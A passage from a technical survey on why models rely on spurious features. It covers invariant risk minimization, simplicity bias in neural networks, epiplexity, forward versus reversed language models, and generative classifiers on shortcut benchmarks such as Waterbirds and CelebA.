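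The penalty doesn't always work. Kamath and colleagues change the numbers so that shape agrees with the label 90% of the time, while colour agrees with it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. When the colour correlation reverses at test, the exact version of IRM has a loss of 0.18 and ordinary training has a loss of 0.28, but the version that checks only rescaling has a loss of 0.38. A symmetric predictor has two free numbers, its output when shape and colour agree and its output when they disagree. Some values of these numbers make the predictor use colour and still pass the rescaling check in both environments, and one such predictor has a lower training error than the shape-only predictor. More environments of the same kind don't help, because a predictor that passes the check at two levels of colour agreement passes it at all of them. This failure can happen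 when shape disagrees with the label less than about 14.6% of the time, a range cited in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022). The original design is outside that range because shape disagrees with the label 25% of the time.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) derives exact conditions for the method to succeed in a linear model and finds that it more often fails. Under mild conditions, a predictor that uses only non-invariant features can satisfy the method's constraint and have a lower training error than the best invariant predictor. Choosing between trained models is also difficult. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) finds that when the reversed-colour environment is left out of training, models with similar errors in the training environments can have very different errors in that environment.

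Behnam and Wang (2026) argue in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* that different causal structures require incompatible constraints on which distribution should stay the same across environments. If the label causes the features, P(features given label) should be invariant, but if the features cause the label, P(label given features) should be. This difference doesn't show up in the coloured digits, because both labels are equally common in every environment.

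Suppose instead that the label causes the shape, again with 75% agreement, and that label 1 rises from 50% to 80% of images in one environment. The probability of label 1 given its matching shape then rises from 75% to 92%. IRM would reject shape because the best classifier has changed, even though the mechanism that produces shape from the label has not. Behnam and Wang therefore measure how far a representation violates each constraint while it learns to predict, and give most weight to the constraint that the representation can satisfy without losing accuracy. They assume that one of three causal structures generated the data and that the environments vary enough to tell them apart.

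### When simplicity breaks a tie

Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, prove that a preference for simplicity can lead to correct predictions on unfamiliar inputs. In their setting, P(label given input) is the same in training and at test, and only the inputs differ. Many parameter settings fit the training distribution equally well, because it doesn't cover the new inputs. Ge and colleagues assume that the true setting β\* is the simplest of these, as measured by a function R such as the sum of the squared parameters. The learner minimises

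average training loss + λ × R(β).

Their first theorem assumes a constant gap Δ, meaning that R is at least Δ higher for every other setting that fits equally well. With n training examples, the extra loss on the new inputs then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, apart from a logarithmic factor. The bound has two parts: one depends on how precisely the training inputs determine the parameters that matter for the new inputs, and the other is proportional to 1/Δ².

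The second theorem covers a vanishing gap, where alternatives can be almost as simple as the true setting. It requires any such alternative to have almost the same parameters. If its R is higher by a small amount d, its distance from β\* can be at most d^τ, with τ at least 9. The extra loss then shrinks in proportion to n^(−1 + 2/(3τ)), again apart from a logarithmic factor. For τ = 9 this is about n^(−0.93), almost as fast as with a constant gap. The requirement is severe, because an alternative whose R is higher by 0.1 must have parameters within a billionth of the true ones.

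The idea came from image generation, where Ge and colleagues trained a model to draw circles that vary in size, colour and background. The training data contained four of the eight combinations, and the model drew the other four correctly. To study this in a simpler setting, they trained a small network with 128 hidden units to copy three numbers from input to output. The training inputs lay near four corners of a cube, and the network also copied inputs near the other four corners. Its mean squared error on those inputs was between 0.004 and 0.016, compared with 0.0006 in training.

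For comparison, they trained networks to copy near the first four corners and do something else near the rest, such as moving each corner to a random place or swapping corners. The sum of squared weights was larger in these networks than in the first. This result fits the assumption that the intended rule is the simplest one. It is weaker evidence about why the first network found that rule, because the comparison networks were trained on twice as many examples, half of them chosen to break the pattern. The sum of squared weights is also only one of several measures of simplicity in networks.

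In the copying task, what the network does near the unseen corners doesn't affect its training loss, so a preference for simplicity can determine what it does there. With the coloured digits, ignoring colour raises the training loss by 0.30 bits per label. The shape-only predictor is therefore not among the settings that fit best, and the simplicity comparison in the theorems covers only those settings. More data doesn't change this, because λ shrinks towards zero as n grows in both theorems, so a lasting difference in average training loss eventually outweighs any fixed difference in simplicity. The coloured digits also violate the assumption that P(label given input) stays the same.

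Even when two rules fit the training data equally well, the simpler one may be spurious. If shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly in training, a preference for short programs would favour colour. Arjovsky and colleagues give a numerical example. In a simplified version, the label is a million times its cause, and an effect of the label is a million times the label. Predicting the label from the cause requires a coefficient of 1,000,000, and predicting it from the effect requires 0.000001, so a penalty on squared coefficients favours the effect. Measuring the cause in much smaller units and the effect in much larger ones would reverse the preference.

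### What would have to be true

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, study the more usual case, in which predictors differ in both simplicity and fit. They use a two-part code for the labels alone, given the inputs. With N training examples, the best predictor minimises

bits to describe the predictor + N × average extra bits per label,

where the extra bits are those beyond what the true P(label given input) would need. The first part is fixed and the second grows with N, so small samples favour simple predictors and large samples favour accurate ones.

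The learner may therefore rely on the invariant feature only when the amount of data is between a lower and an upper limit. If the invariant feature predicts better than a spurious one but takes more bits to describe, the learner switches to it only once N is large enough for the bits saved by better prediction to exceed the extra bits of description. If the inputs also contain complicated clues about the environment, a still larger sample makes those worth describing too, and the learner moves away from the invariant feature. A classifier trained on an amount of data between the two limits can therefore be more robust than one trained on more data. The original coloured digits have no such range, because colour is both simpler and more predictive than shape.

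To test this, Marty and colleagues trained networks on a variant of the coloured digits that also had watermarks specific to each environment. The sample size at which a network switched from relying mainly on one feature to another correlated at 0.976 with the size they had calculated. Part of this agreement follows from their method, since they measure a feature's complexity by how quickly a network learns it. The networks switched gradually, whereas the calculation gives a sudden change.

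Together, these results suggest when a preference for simplicity would select invariant features:

- Spurious features add little once the classifier uses the invariant ones. In the cow photographs, knowing that there is grass would have to save fewer bits on the labels than it takes to describe a grass detector. This is plausible if the animal's shape almost always settles the label, but not if many of the animals are blurred or half hidden.
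- Among the rules that fit about equally well, the invariant one is the simplest by the measure that the training method actually favours. A short causal description of the whole data set doesn't guarantee this.
- The training set is large enough to pay for describing the invariant features, but not so large that it also pays for describing clues to the environment.
- The invariant features are present in the data, and their relation to the label really does hold in the new environment. Many of the survey tasks probably failed this condition, because important causes were missing or their effects differed between regions.

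More varied training data can help with the first condition. If we add a third environment of the same size, in which colour agrees with the label 10% of the time, the pooled agreement falls from 85% to 60%. The weight of colour drops to 0.41, below shape's weight of 1.10, so the classifier follows shape whenever the two disagree. It is right on 75% of the images in every environment, although its confidence still depends on colour.

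## The kind of simplicity that gradient descent prefers

The shortest-description postulate measures simplicity by program length, but gradient descent doesn't train neural networks by searching for short programs. The functions it finds easily are simple in a different sense, so the invariant rule can be the simplest by one measure but not by the other.

### Five measures

Researchers have used at least five measures of how simple a function is:

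- **Program length** is Kolmogorov complexity. To approximate it, researchers list the function's outputs in a fixed order and compress the list. Lempel–Ziv compression, for example, builds a dictionary of the patterns in the list, and a small dictionary indicates a simple function.
- **Weight norm** is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in a network that computes the function. Ge and colleagues compared sums of squared weights in their copying experiment.
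- **Frequency** treats a function as a sum of waves. A function is simple if slow waves make up most of it. For functions of bits, the waves are parities, and the frequency of a parity is the number of bits it depends on.
- **Sensitivity** is the average number of single-bit changes to an input that change the output. For continuous inputs, a similar measure is total variation, which adds up every rise and fall of the output along a straight line between two inputs. A function that climbs once from 0 to 1 has a total variation of 1, and one that climbs and falls back five times has a total variation of 10.
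- **Nearness to linear** depends on how many straight pieces the boundary between two labels needs. One piece is the simplest case.

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) also considers a cruder measure, the entropy of a function's outputs, which it describes as weak. For example, a rule that outputs 1 for every second input is regular but has the highest possible entropy. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) argues that several earlier measures work only on carefully controlled data sets and proposes one based on frequency.

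### Three rules on a thousand bits

Let an input consist of 1,000 random bits, each −1 or 1, and consider three ways to label it.

The first rule is **parity**, the product of all the bits. A lamp works this way if any of 1,000 switches can toggle it. A short loop can compute parity. If the label is the parity of an unknown subset of the bits, Gaussian elimination, the usual method for solving linear equations, can identify the subset from a number of examples that grows only in proportion to the number of bits.

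Gradient descent gets almost no useful signal from this problem. Someone who knows 999 of the bits still has an even chance of guessing the label, so a partly correct rule does no better than guessing. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) shows that for problems of this kind, the gradient is nearly the same whichever function generated the labels, and that a larger network doesn't help. This left open why networks also fail on one particular parity, such as the product of all the bits. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves that networks with one hidden layer fail on a fixed parity when they start from random Gaussian weights and each training step includes a little noise. For almost all weights, the gradient is exponentially small in the number of bits, so training amounts to a random walk.

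Their theorem has large constants, but it still applies to long training runs. The training objective is 0 for an uninformative network and −1 for one that computes the parity. With 3,000 bits, 3,001 hidden units and noise of variance 1, the objective would almost certainly still be within 10⁻⁷² of 0 after 20 billion steps of ordinary size. Yet a network of this width can compute the parity exactly, with a weight norm of at most 6 times the number of bits to the power of 3/2. The theorem doesn't rule out learning a parity of a few bits. It also doesn't cover every starting point, since *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) shows that deep learning can learn parities from a carefully prepared one.

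The second rule is **linear with random weights**. We draw 1,000 weights from a Gaussian, multiply each input bit by its weight, and take the sign of the sum as the label. At ten bits per weight, the program is about 10,000 bits long. But each input bit has its own small correlation with the label, typically about 0.02, and the gradient contains all of these correlations. A single gradient step from zero weights on 10,000 examples gives a rule that is right on about 88% of new inputs.

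The third rule produces **pseudorandom output** by encrypting the input with a secret 256-bit key and using one bit of the result as the label. The program consists of the key and a standard encryption routine. If the encryption is secure, no fast algorithm can distinguish the labels from coin flips without the key. A large network could memorise the training labels, but it would do no better than chance on new inputs.

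| Rule | Program | Single-bit changes that flip the label | Can a network learn it from examples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Short | 1,000 of 1,000 | No, with standard training |
| Random linear rule | About 10,000 bits | About 20 of 1,000 | Yes |
| Pseudorandom output | Short | About 500 of 1,000 | No |

The linear rule is the most complex of the three by program length, but it is the only one that gradient descent can learn. It is the simplest by sensitivity. Sensitivity is also an imperfect guide, because it ranks parity as more complex than pseudorandom output even though a fast algorithm can learn parity.

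### What networks compute before training

A large network can fit its training examples in an enormous number of ways, most of them useless. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied why networks still tend to find useful ones. They used functions that take seven bits and return one. Such a function has 128 possible inputs, so a list of 128 zeros and ones describes it completely, and there are 2¹²⁸ such functions. After training on 64 inputs, 2⁶⁴ functions still fit perfectly. A learner that picked one of these at random would do no better than chance on the remaining inputs.

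Mingard and colleagues gave a ten-layer network random weights 100 million times and recorded which functions it computed. They measured each function's complexity K by Lempel–Ziv compression of its list of outputs. A function's probability fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2ᴷ, so each level of complexity is about equally likely.

A slightly weaker preference would be much less useful. If the probability fell as 2 to the power of −0.8K, functions of complexity 100 would together be 2¹⁸, or about 260,000, times as likely as functions of complexity 10. Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference in this way by increasing the spread of the initial weights in networks whose units apply tanh, an S-shaped function. At the largest spread, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but complex functions outnumber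 the simplest ones by an even larger factor.

They then trained both kinds of network until they made no errors on the 64 training inputs. With small initial weights, the networks predicted the other outputs well when the target function was simple. With large initial weights, they did much worse on the same targets. Both did poorly on very complex targets. The probabilities from the untrained networks, multiplied by the chance that a function of each complexity fits the training set, closely predicted the complexity of the functions that training found. Most of the preference for simple functions was therefore present before gradient descent began.

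Mingard and colleagues found a similar pattern with images. When they trained networks on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 small photographs, the networks with larger initial weights made more errors on new images. For the digits, the difference shrank when they corrupted a quarter or half of the labels, which made the target more complex. They couldn't make the preference for simplicity much stronger than usual, so the experiments don't show what happens when it is too strong.

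These results are consistent with the failure on parity. Mingard and colleagues describe the established form of the preference for simplicity as an upper bound on a function's probability. The bound means that complex functions must be rare, but simple functions can be rare too. Gradient descent fails to learn long parities even though a short program can print their whole list of outputs. The list for eight bits, for example, is the list for seven followed by the same list with zeros and ones swapped.

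### How the preference depends on the architecture

The preference also depends on the network's components. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) measured the complexity of the functions computed by untrained networks in three ways: by frequency, by the order of the polynomials needed to describe the function, and by Lempel–Ziv compressibility. ReLU, the most common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Nearly all random ReLU networks computed simple functions by all three measures, at any depth and with weights of any size. With tanh or sine activations, complexity rose steeply with depth and the size of the weights. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, lowered complexity, while multiplying internal signals together, as attention layers do, raised it. The number of units per layer made no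 difference.

Teney and colleagues then trained networks to add several whole numbers, divide the sum by 10, 7 or 4, and report whether the remainder was in the lower part of its range. A smaller divisor makes the label alternate more often as the sum grows. ReLU networks fitted all three training sets but predicted new cases only when the divisor was 10. Some networks with other activations learned all three versions once the researchers tuned a number that scales each unit's input.

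The same number determined which feature a network used in a variant of the coloured digits. Each image showed a digit beside a coloured band, and the label increased with both the digit's value and the colour's intensity. At a low setting, which favours simple functions, networks relied on colour. Their accuracy on the digit peaked at an intermediate setting and fell at higher ones. So a weaker preference for simplicity can lead networks to use the invariant feature, but choosing the right setting requires knowing how complex that feature is.

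Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, used an outer training loop to learn the activation function, adjusting about 50 points that defined it to improve predictions on held-out data. For image classification, a search that started from ReLU ended at a smooth variant that closely resembles GeLU, another common activation function, and accuracy hardly improved. When the network had to output the digit as a number instead of choosing a category, irregular activation functions did clearly better, and the more accurate networks computed functions with higher total variation. On 16 tabular data sets, ordinary networks were generally worse than decision trees, but networks with learned activations matched the trees.

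These results fit the view that designers settled on ReLU and similar activation functions because they suit images. The results give no reason to expect the same preference to suit every causal mechanism. The measures are also incomplete, because some networks with equal total variation differed in accuracy.

### Features that a network ignores

A network that prefers simple functions may ignore complex features entirely, rather than just use them less than simple ones. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built data sets in which each of 50 features predicts the label perfectly. For one feature, a single threshold separates the labels. For each of the other 49, the labels alternate across five bands, so a classifier needs four thresholds.

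To find out which features a network used, the researchers shuffled some of them between examples, which removes any relation to the label. When they shuffled the simple feature, the network's predictions became no better than chance, scoring 0.5 where 1.0 is perfect. When they shuffled all the complex features instead, the score stayed at 1.0. Networks trained on images of a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck likewise used only the digit. Such a network would fail in a new environment where the digit no longer matched the vehicle, even though the photograph still showed the right answer.

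They also made the simple feature less reliable by replacing its values in 10% of the examples with ones that carry no information about the label. A classifier that uses only this feature can then reach at most 95% accuracy, while one that uses any single complex feature can still reach 100%. The networks still relied on the simple feature.

An ideal compressor would soon stop relying on the simple feature. That feature is uninformative for 10% of examples, whose labels take one bit each to encode, or 0.1 bits per label on average across the data. A complex feature needs three extra thresholds at ten bits each, so it would give the shorter description after about 300 examples. Marty and colleagues' two-part code would therefore predict a switch if complexity meant the number of parameters. In their experiments, complexity meant how slowly a network learns a feature, and by that measure the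 complex features would need far more bits.

Shah and colleagues chose features whose complexity they could control exactly, but natural photographs rarely divide into such features. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) say researchers have relied on constructed data because they lack a general definition of a feature. They rigorously define simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer.

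### Epiplexity

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, which is why it classes pseudorandom output as simple. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, add a time limit to the two-part code. They consider only programs that can compute probabilities and draw samples within T steps. Among these, let P\* be the program that minimises

length of the program + expected number of bits to encode the data with its help.

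The first part, the length of P\*, is the data's **epiplexity**, which measures the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract. The second part is the data's **time-bounded entropy**, which measures what still looks random to that learner.

Coin flips have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because the best program assigns every outcome the same probability. A string of alternating zeros and ones has little of either. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure pseudorandom generator looks like coin flips to a learner limited to polynomial time. Suppose the generator expands a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The output's Kolmogorov complexity is at most 256 bits plus the length of the generator's code, but its time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits and its epiplexity is close to a constant.

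In practice they estimate epiplexity from training. The simpler of their two methods adds up the gap between the loss at each step and the final loss. If a model needs 8 bits per token for the first thousand tokens, 5 for the next thousand and 4 from then on, the estimate is 4,000 + 1,000 = 5,000 bits. This method rests on a heuristic argument. Their other method gives an explicit code for the trained model but takes two to ten times as long.

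They tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of cells that all update by one short rule, by training models to predict the row after 48 updates. Rule 15 produces a regular pattern, which the models learned immediately. Rule 30 produces a pattern that looks chaotic, and the models learned nothing from it. Rule 54 produces patterns that move and collide, and the models kept improving as training went on. The programs for the three rules are almost the same length, but Rule 15 gave data with little information, Rule 30 gave data with only random information, and Rule 54 gave data with a lot of structure.

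The rule that a model learns can also change with its computing power. In another experiment with rule 54, models with little computing power learned a longer list of regularities as that power increased. Above a certain level, a model that could work through the intermediate rows suddenly did better and epiplexity dropped, probably because the model had found the short update rule. So a short causal mechanism may be the best description only for a learner with enough computing power to run it.

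### When the order of the data matters

With unlimited computing power, describing x and then y takes about as many bits as describing y and then x, by the symmetry of information. Finzi and colleagues prove that this fails for a time-limited learner. Let f be a one-way permutation, a reversible function that is easy to compute but hard to invert, and let y = f(x) for a random string x of n bits. Describing x takes n bits, and y then takes almost none. Describing y first also takes n bits, but the learner can't recover x from it, so describing x takes extra bits, whose number grows faster than the logarithm of n. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist.

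They compared two ways of ordering the data in a large collection of chess games. One version listed the moves and then the final position, and the other gave the final position first. The moves cause the position, which can be computed from them just by following the rules. Working out the moves from the position is harder. Putting the position first gave higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, so the causal order had the shorter total description. With very little computing power, the two orders gave the same results.

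Finzi and colleagues then trained both models further on two new tasks. The models did equally well at finding the best move in chess puzzles, but the model trained on the harder, anticausal order was clearly more accurate at judging which side is ahead and by how much. Its training loss had been worse, but it had apparently learned more about chess positions. This is one comparison in one game, and they stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better results on any particular task, since the structure may be irrelevant to that task.

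The causal order was therefore easier to compress, but the model learned less from it that it could reuse. The shortest-description postulate does not imply this, because it is about the shortest way to describe a distribution, not what a learner gains from a harder description.

### Forward and reversed text

Language models show a similar difference. Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, trained pairs of identical models, one to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) and the other to predict the previous one. If both learned the true distribution, their average losses would be equal. The table shows how much higher the backward model's loss was.

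| Parameters | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | −0.33% | +0.15% |
| 22 million | +0.11% | +1.49% |
| 162 million | +0.49% | +2.07% |
| 405 million | +0.76% | +2.65% |

The gap was small but grew with the size of the model and the length of text the model could use. It had the same sign in all eight languages of the main comparison. Reversing the text before dividing it into tokens didn't remove the gap.

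Papadopoulos and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that some calculations are hard to invert. They trained models on pairs of prime numbers below 100,000 followed by their product. An ideal model would have a loss of 17.6 nats in either direction. The forward model reached 22.2 nats, but the backward model reached only about 30 because it had to factor the product.

The other explanation is sparsity. Suppose a map from 20 input bits to 20 output bits sets y₁ = x₁ and makes every later yᵢ the sum of xᵢ₋₁ and xᵢ, where 1 + 1 counts as 0. Each output bit depends on at most two input bits, so the map has 39 connections. Its inverse has 210, because each xᵢ is the sum of y₁ to yᵢ. The last input bit is therefore the parity of all 20 output bits, a kind of function that is hard to learn by gradient descent. In the experiments, models learned sparse maps more easily than dense ones. When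 a map they had already learned was changed slightly, forward models also had a lower loss than backward ones after 400 more training steps, although the difference was within the margin of error for the smallest change. This resembles the faster adaptation that Bengio and colleagues looked for.

The claim that natural language is sparse in this sense is still a conjecture. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that people can pass on a change to a language only if it is easy to learn in the forward direction. The order of a text also only roughly matches the causal order. A writer chooses each word after the earlier ones, but the author of a murder mystery may pick the culprit first and then invent the clues, so part of the last chapter can be a cause of the first.

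A higher loss also doesn't necessarily make a model less useful. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed neuroscience papers predicted text less well than forward models at all three sizes tested, but performed about as well on BrainBench, a neuroscience benchmark. The harder, reversed order gave no clear advantage, unlike in the chess experiment.

### When the measures agree about a mechanism

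A smooth mechanism with few causes is simple by all five measures. For example, the law by which air cools with height can be written as a short program, needs only small weights, changes slowly and is nearly linear. The same is true of its inverse, so the agreement between measures doesn't help identify the causal direction. It also doesn't ensure that a learner picks the invariant feature. In the coloured digits, the invariant feature is shape, but colour is simpler by all five measures.

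The measures give different results for mechanisms with many parts. If thousands of genes each have a small, separate effect on height, the mechanism takes a long program to describe, but gradient descent can learn it easily given enough data. The lamp with 1,000 switches has a short mechanism that stays the same in every house, but a network trained on switch positions and the time of day would probably learn only that the lamp tends to be on at night.

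Most of these measures can't detect a match between a function and a distribution, because frequency, sensitivity and nearness to linear each describe one function at a time. In the example with two Gaussians, the evidence against Y → X was that the sigmoid matched P(Y). By these measures, that sigmoid is no simpler than an equally steep one with its midpoint elsewhere. The match shortens a description only if the same code has to cover both P(Y) and P(X given Y), and a network that learns only to predict X from Y never has to describe P(Y).

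## Experiments with generative classifiers

A **generative classifier** learns P(input given label) and then uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable label, so it has to model features that a network trained only to predict labels can ignore. To model photographs of cows, it has to learn the animal's shape even if the grass is enough to predict the label. It may still not rely on the shape to classify, since even a correct generative model of the coloured digits relied on colour. If generative training does favour invariant features, the reason is probably how models learn from limited data.

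### An older comparison

*On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) compares naive Bayes with logistic regression, both of which separate the labels with a linear boundary. Naive Bayes is generative and treats the features as independent given the label, while logistic regression is discriminative and fits the boundary directly. With unlimited data, logistic regression finds the best linear boundary, so naive Bayes can at most equal it. But naive Bayes can approach its own final error with far fewer examples. The number it needs may grow only with the logarithm of the number of features, whereas the number logistic regression needs can grow in proportion to the number of features.

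Naive Bayes learns from few examples because it estimates each feature's probabilities separately. Ng and Jordan's argument implies that 335 examples of each label are enough to get every estimate within 0.1 of the truth with 95% confidence if there are 10 features, and 565 are enough if there are 1,000. Accurate estimates lead to accurate predictions only if enough of the features are related to the label.

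On 15 data sets, naive Bayes usually did better with few training examples, and logistic regression usually caught up as the number grew, except on some very small data sets. Xue and Titterington, in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, later questioned whether two such distinct regimes exist. The training and test examples came from the same distribution, so the experiments tested the effect of sample size, not of changes between environments.

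### Turning generators into classifiers

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. During training, it receives an image with random noise added, together with the image's label, and learns to predict the noise. To classify a new image, we add noise to it and have the model predict that noise once for each possible label. We then choose the label with the smallest average error, because this error approximates −log P(image given label).

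For text, a language model can take the label as input and then predict the words one by one. The product of the word probabilities is P(text given label), and the model has to process the text once for each label. In both cases, the classifier picks the label that gives the input the shortest code.

Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, tested three large image generators in this way without training them further. Some of the test images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the shape of a dog with the texture of a clock. Of the generators' answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 92% to 99% matched the shape, compared with an average of 96% for people and 21% for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier.

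Generative training may not be the reason these classifiers prefer shape to texture. Noise hides fine texture more than it hides overall shape, so Jaini and colleagues trained and tested a ResNet-50 on images with noise like that used in diffusion. It chose shape over texture 78% of the time, although it was still a discriminative classifier. Its accuracy on unusual images fell from 56% to 43%, so a preference for shape doesn't guarantee robustness. Noise can't explain the result for Parti, one of the three generators, because Parti doesn't use diffusion. But all three generators also differed from the ordinary classifiers in size and training data, which may also have affected the results.

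### Five benchmarks

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, removed most of the differences in training data by training the classifiers from scratch on the same examples. They used five standard benchmarks:

- Waterbirds contains water birds and land birds, mostly against matching backgrounds.
- CelebA asks whether a person is blond, and very few of the blond people in it are men.
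- Camelyon contains microscope images of tissue from three hospitals, with a fourth hospital for testing.
- FMoW contains satellite images from different regions and periods.
- CivilComments asks whether an online comment is toxic.

Four of the benchmarks use **worst-group accuracy**, which is a classifier's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate, such as blond men. Camelyon uses accuracy at the new hospital. The researchers chose settings and decided when to stop training using only data that resembled the training data, so no method could adjust to the shift in advance.

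The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Best alternative" is the highest score among standard training and three discriminative methods designed to reduce reliance on spurious features.

| Benchmark | Average: standard | Average: generative | After shift or worst group: standard | Best alternative | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
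| Camelyon | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

The generative classifier comes first on all five benchmarks under distribution shift, but the size of its lead varies. On Waterbirds it leads every alternative by more than 46 points. On CelebA it beats standard training by 19 points, but a method that only balances the labels comes within half a point of it.

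Li and colleagues also compared many training runs to see whether generative classifiers do better under distribution shift than their ordinary accuracy would predict. The generative classifiers do better on CelebA and CivilComments, and perhaps on Camelyon, where the results are noisy. On Waterbirds and FMoW, generative and discriminative classifiers follow the same trend line between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift. The large gain on Waterbirds is therefore in line with the generative classifier's higher ordinary accuracy and isn't separate evidence of robustness.

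On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rises by 8 points while average accuracy falls by almost 11. Part of this trade-off could come from how the classifier treats rare labels. The general formula multiplies P(input given label) by P(label), but the procedures Li and colleagues describe for images and text choose the label with the highest P(input given label). This treats all labels as equally common.

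Suppose a tenth of comments are toxic, and each comment has a score drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and mean 1 if the comment is toxic or −1 if it isn't. A classifier that accounts for toxic comments being rare is right on 93% of all comments but only 46% of toxic ones. If it treats the labels as equally common, it is right on 84% of both. Worst-group accuracy rises 38 points and average accuracy falls 9, although the classifier uses the same feature. This effect probably isn't the whole explanation for CivilComments, because balancing the labels in discriminative training raised worst-group accuracy to 58.1% and lowered the average by only half a point.

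### Tests of rival explanations

The proposed explanation is that a discriminative network soon fits most examples using the spurious feature, after which those examples barely change it. Li and colleagues tested this on CivilComments by measuring how strongly each example would still change the network. For the discriminative network, the effect quickly vanished in the majority group of comments and eventually shrank in the minority group too. For the generative model, it stayed about equally strong in both groups and even grew slightly. This fits the explanation but doesn't confirm it, since a generative model can always make a particular comment more probable, for example by memorising its wording.

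A more informative test used the same architecture with three training objectives on CivilComments.

| Model learns | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| P(label given text) | 91.4 | 35.7 |
| P(text) and P(label given text) | 91.7 | 35.4 |
| P(text given label) | 79.8 | 61.4 |

The second model also has to account for the whole text, because it predicts every word before the label. It gains nothing from this, so accounting for the whole text is not enough. In the third model, the evidence for a label has to come from the probabilities of all the words.

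Once we include P(label), the second and third rows factorize the same joint distribution in opposite directions. If both models learned that distribution perfectly, they would make the same predictions. So the 26-point difference must come from imperfect learning, except for any part caused by treating the labels as equally common.

The size of the generative model's lead also depends on the architecture of the discriminative model. The main comparison used an encoder, which reads the whole text at once. Its worst-group accuracy was 53.3%, 8 points below the generative model's. The discriminative model in the matched test reached only 35.7%, which is 26 points below.

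For images, the architectures weren't matched. The diffusion model had 395 million parameters and the smallest discriminative network had 26 million. Larger discriminative networks did no better on Waterbirds or Camelyon, and on FMoW only the first increase in size helped. This makes size an unlikely explanation for the difference in results, but the two kinds of network also process images differently.

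The diffusion models weren't trained entirely from scratch either, because they worked on images compressed by a model that had been trained on other data. Li and colleagues replaced this compressor with a linear method fitted separately to each data set. Results improved on CelebA and Camelyon, but worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%. That is still far above the 32.9% of the best alternative, but more than a third of the original lead on Waterbirds depended on the pretrained compressor.

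They also gave a discriminative network an advantage by pretraining it on 1.2 million labelled photographs. This helped on CelebA but closed little of the gap in robustness.

### When each kind of training wins

To study when generative training helps, Li and colleagues used an artificial problem in which the label y is −1 or 1. A core feature is Gaussian with mean y and standard deviation σ. A spurious feature equals yB in 90% of examples, the majority, and −yB in the other 10%, the minority. About a thousand other features are noise. They compared linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a generative method that models each label's examples as a Gaussian with the same covariance for both labels, with logistic regression, a discriminative method.

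Suppose B = 1, σ = 0.6 and data is unlimited. LDA divides each feature's mean for label 1 by its variance within a label. The core feature gets a weight of 1/0.36 = 2.78. The spurious feature has a mean of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so its weight is 0.8/0.36 = 2.22. Logistic regression learns the correct odds, which on the same scale give the spurious feature a weight of ½ ln 9 = 1.10. LDA's weight is about twice as large because LDA treats this two-valued feature as Gaussian.

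| Classifier | Majority | Minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| LDA | 99.9% | 63% | 96% |
| Logistic regression | 99% | 84% | 98% |

Here the generative classifier relies more on the spurious feature and is less accurate on average. In Li and colleagues' simulations with σ = 0.6, LDA also did worse than logistic regression, both on average and on the minority.

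If σ is 0.15 instead, the core feature's weight in LDA rises to 44.4 and the spurious feature hardly matters. Given enough data, logistic regression would also learn to ignore the spurious feature. But with 32 examples and a thousand noise features, every example has an almost unique pattern of noise, so logistic regression can fit the training labels partly by memorising these patterns. Among the rules that fit, it moves towards the one with the smallest weights, which favours features with large values, whether or not they are reliable.

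Suppose 29 of the 32 examples belong to the majority, the noise features have a variance of 0.36, and B is 3. The smallest weights that fit are then about 0.06 for the core feature and 0.11 for the spurious one. The spurious feature's values are three times as large, so it contributes almost six times as much to the prediction. The resulting rule correctly classifies more than 99% of new majority examples and about 1% of new minority ones.

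In the simulations with σ = 0.15, LDA gave the spurious feature almost no weight after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. Generative training tended to do better both on average and on the minority when the noise was strong, as did discriminative training when it was weak. Over a range of noise levels in between, discriminative training did better on average but generative training did better on the minority.

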